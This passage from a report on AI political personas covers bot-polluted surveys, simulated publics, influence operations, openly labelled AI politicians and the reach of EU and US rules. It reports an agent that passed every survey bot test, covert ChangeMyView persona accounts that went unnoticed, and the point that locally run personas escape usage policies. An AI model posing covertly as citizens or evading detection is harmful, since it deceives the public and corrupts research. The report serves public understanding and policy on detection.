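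A study funded by Prolific found much less evidence of bots in survey data. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The researchers recruited people with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference. They think the flagged responses came from older scripted bots, because the answers were poor and chatbots did better than humans on the same questions. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test the tool.

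Both studies suggest the problem is concentrated on certain platforms. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, researcher Leib Litman describes a global trade in which people fill out surveys under false identities for money. AI assistance may also be far more common than autonomous agents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, although this doesn't prove they all used AI.

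In a study by Zhang and colleagues, MTurk respondents rated using AI in surveys as far more ethical than the in-person group did (2.33 against 0.86). After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. It isn't surprising that the flagged responses affected this question, and we don't know whether they would affect an ordinary political question.

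The cost of evading detection may be a stronger deterrent to people who want money than to people who want influence. In the same study, an expert who knew all the tests built an agent that the researchers never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so it would have lost money, but someone trying to change a poll wouldn't need to make a profit.

### Speaking for a group without asking it

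Caricature can happen without any intention to deceive. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes research that compared models' answers with the opinions of 60 American demographic groups. The models' default answers matched none of the groups well, and telling the models to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly. The study suggests that demographic traits alone leave out too much, including people's moral values.

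A synthetic public can misrepresent a group by getting its average opinion wrong, but also by making its members too alike. A politician who relied on simulated Democrats that were more uniform than real ones might conclude that a compromise had no supporters in the party. People who let AI write their survey answers may cause a similar problem. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) examines how this makes answers more alike.

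Some researchers want to use personas to make discussions more inclusive. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote 21,600 comments for simulated Reddit discussions. In one condition, the program favoured personas from groups that took little part in the real forums. For instance, it chose a female persona 80% of the time in discussions about gaming and technology, and a persona over 35 in discussions about popular culture.

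Female personas could raise points that a group of young men had missed. But if they appeared in a real forum, readers might think that women had joined the discussion when in fact one model had written all the comments. The forum would look more representative while women remained absent, and there would be less pressure to find out why. Labelling the personas as synthetic would reduce the deception, but it wouldn't make their opinions accurate.

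Here, retrieving real people's arguments has a clear advantage over inventing them, because a reader could trace a persona's claim to something a member of the group had actually said. The designer would still choose which members to quote, and a consistent set of arguments would probably leave out the group's internal disagreements.

### Are the fears overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce, and that most people see little of it because few look for it. In their view, improving or personalising false content would not make it much more effective, because it would still have to compete for attention.

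The record of influence operations largely supports the skeptics. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes many of the limits on human operators. In The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, Darren Linvill, who researches Chinese operations, calls China's use of AI "interesting but not effective", although improving.

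The sceptics' case is stronger for posts than for conversations. Experiments have found that chatting with a model for a few minutes can shift opinions by several points, which false posts rarely seem to do. But the participants had agreed to take part and were usually paid. The main uncertainty is whether an operator could get large numbers of voters to talk to a persona for that long. Forums such as ChangeMyView show that some people will, but those people are a small and unusual part of the public.

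Exaggerating the threat can also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may be falsely accused of being bots, and opponents of data centres have already faced a similar accusation as a group. The Executive Brief reports that in May 2026 the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said hostility to new data centres was not "organic" and might in some cases be linked to foreign money. The following month, OpenAI found foreign accounts criticising data centres, but said they were exploiting existing concerns and had hardly any reach. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees people who oppose them.

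### Personas that say what they are

Many uses of political personas involve no deception. A student who practises debating against an AI socialist knows it is an AI, and so does someone who talks to a bot playing a typical supporter of the other party.

Politicians have also tried chatbots that are openly presented as AI. In the 2024 British general election, Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion with "AI Steve", an AI version of himself that talked to voters about policy, and received 179 votes. In 2025 the Labour MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions. Such a chatbot has to represent one politician faithfully, and an obvious way to build it is to have it retrieve that politician's recorded positions. It should also be able to say when the politician has no position, which a persona designed to keep talking may not do.

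Openly labelling an account as AI can put people off. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a labelled YouTube account that checked facts in videos about dieting and the "manosphere" and debated with viewers. Some of its comments received likes and started discussions, but one user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. YouTube removed many of the early comments, perhaps because they contained links or a statement that they came from a bot. By contrast, the secret accounts on ChangeMyView ran for four months, apparently without users noticing.

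### Which rules would reach a persona on someone's own computer?

The EU's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rules. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone using AI professionally must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception might well cover articles that a fake journalist places with a real newspaper.

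According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act counts systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, and their stricter duties now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, but it gave generators already on the market extra time to add machine-readable marks.

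The Act also bans deliberately manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A breach would be hard to prove if a persona merely argued well under a false name.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising, fully in force since October 2025, requires a label that identifies who paid for an advertisement. It doesn't cover unpaid personal opinions, which a fake citizen pretends to express. The rules could apply if a campaign paid for the fake citizen, but they would have an effect only if the operator admitted to the payment or got caught.

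More than half of US states have passed laws on AI-made election material. Most of these laws concern deceptive images, audio or video of real candidates, so they usually don't cover invented voters. Some have also failed in court, including two Californian laws that a federal judge struck down in August 2025. An older Californian law, in force since 2019, is more relevant. It bans using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity. But it defines a bot as an account that is almost entirely automated, so it might not apply if a person read and posted each message.

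Developers' usage policies work differently because a company can refuse a request or close an account. OpenAI bans disinformation and fake online engagement. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. In an earlier case, a China-linked network kept posting after OpenAI banned its accounts.

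These policies can be most effective against people who operate openly. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, although the bot told users it was AI. OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited political campaigning and impersonation without consent.

A persona that runs on its operator's own computer is outside the reach of most of these limits.

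| Limit | Does it reach a covert, locally run persona? |
|---|---|
| AI Act disclosure rules | Yes in principle, if it operates in the EU, but the authorities have to find the operator |
| EU political advertising rules | Only if it counts as advertising, for example because someone pays for it |
| California's bot law | Yes, if it is almost fully automated and tries to influence a vote there |
| State deepfake laws | Usually not, unless it imitates a real candidate |
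| Usage policies of hosted models | No |
| Rules of social media platforms and survey panels | Yes, whichever model it uses |

Olejnik points out that hostile operators are unlikely to obey labelling laws, and argues for putting more effort into detecting campaigns than into restricting access to models. Schroeder and colleagues similarly want platforms to look for suspicious coordination among accounts, because this avoids deciding which political claims are true. They don't expect platforms to do this voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the activity that advertisers pay for. They therefore suggest excluding platforms from advertising markets or app stores if they don't comply. They also call for audits and transparency to prevent misuse of the detection systems, and warn that badly designed rules could be used to punish particular platforms for political reasons.
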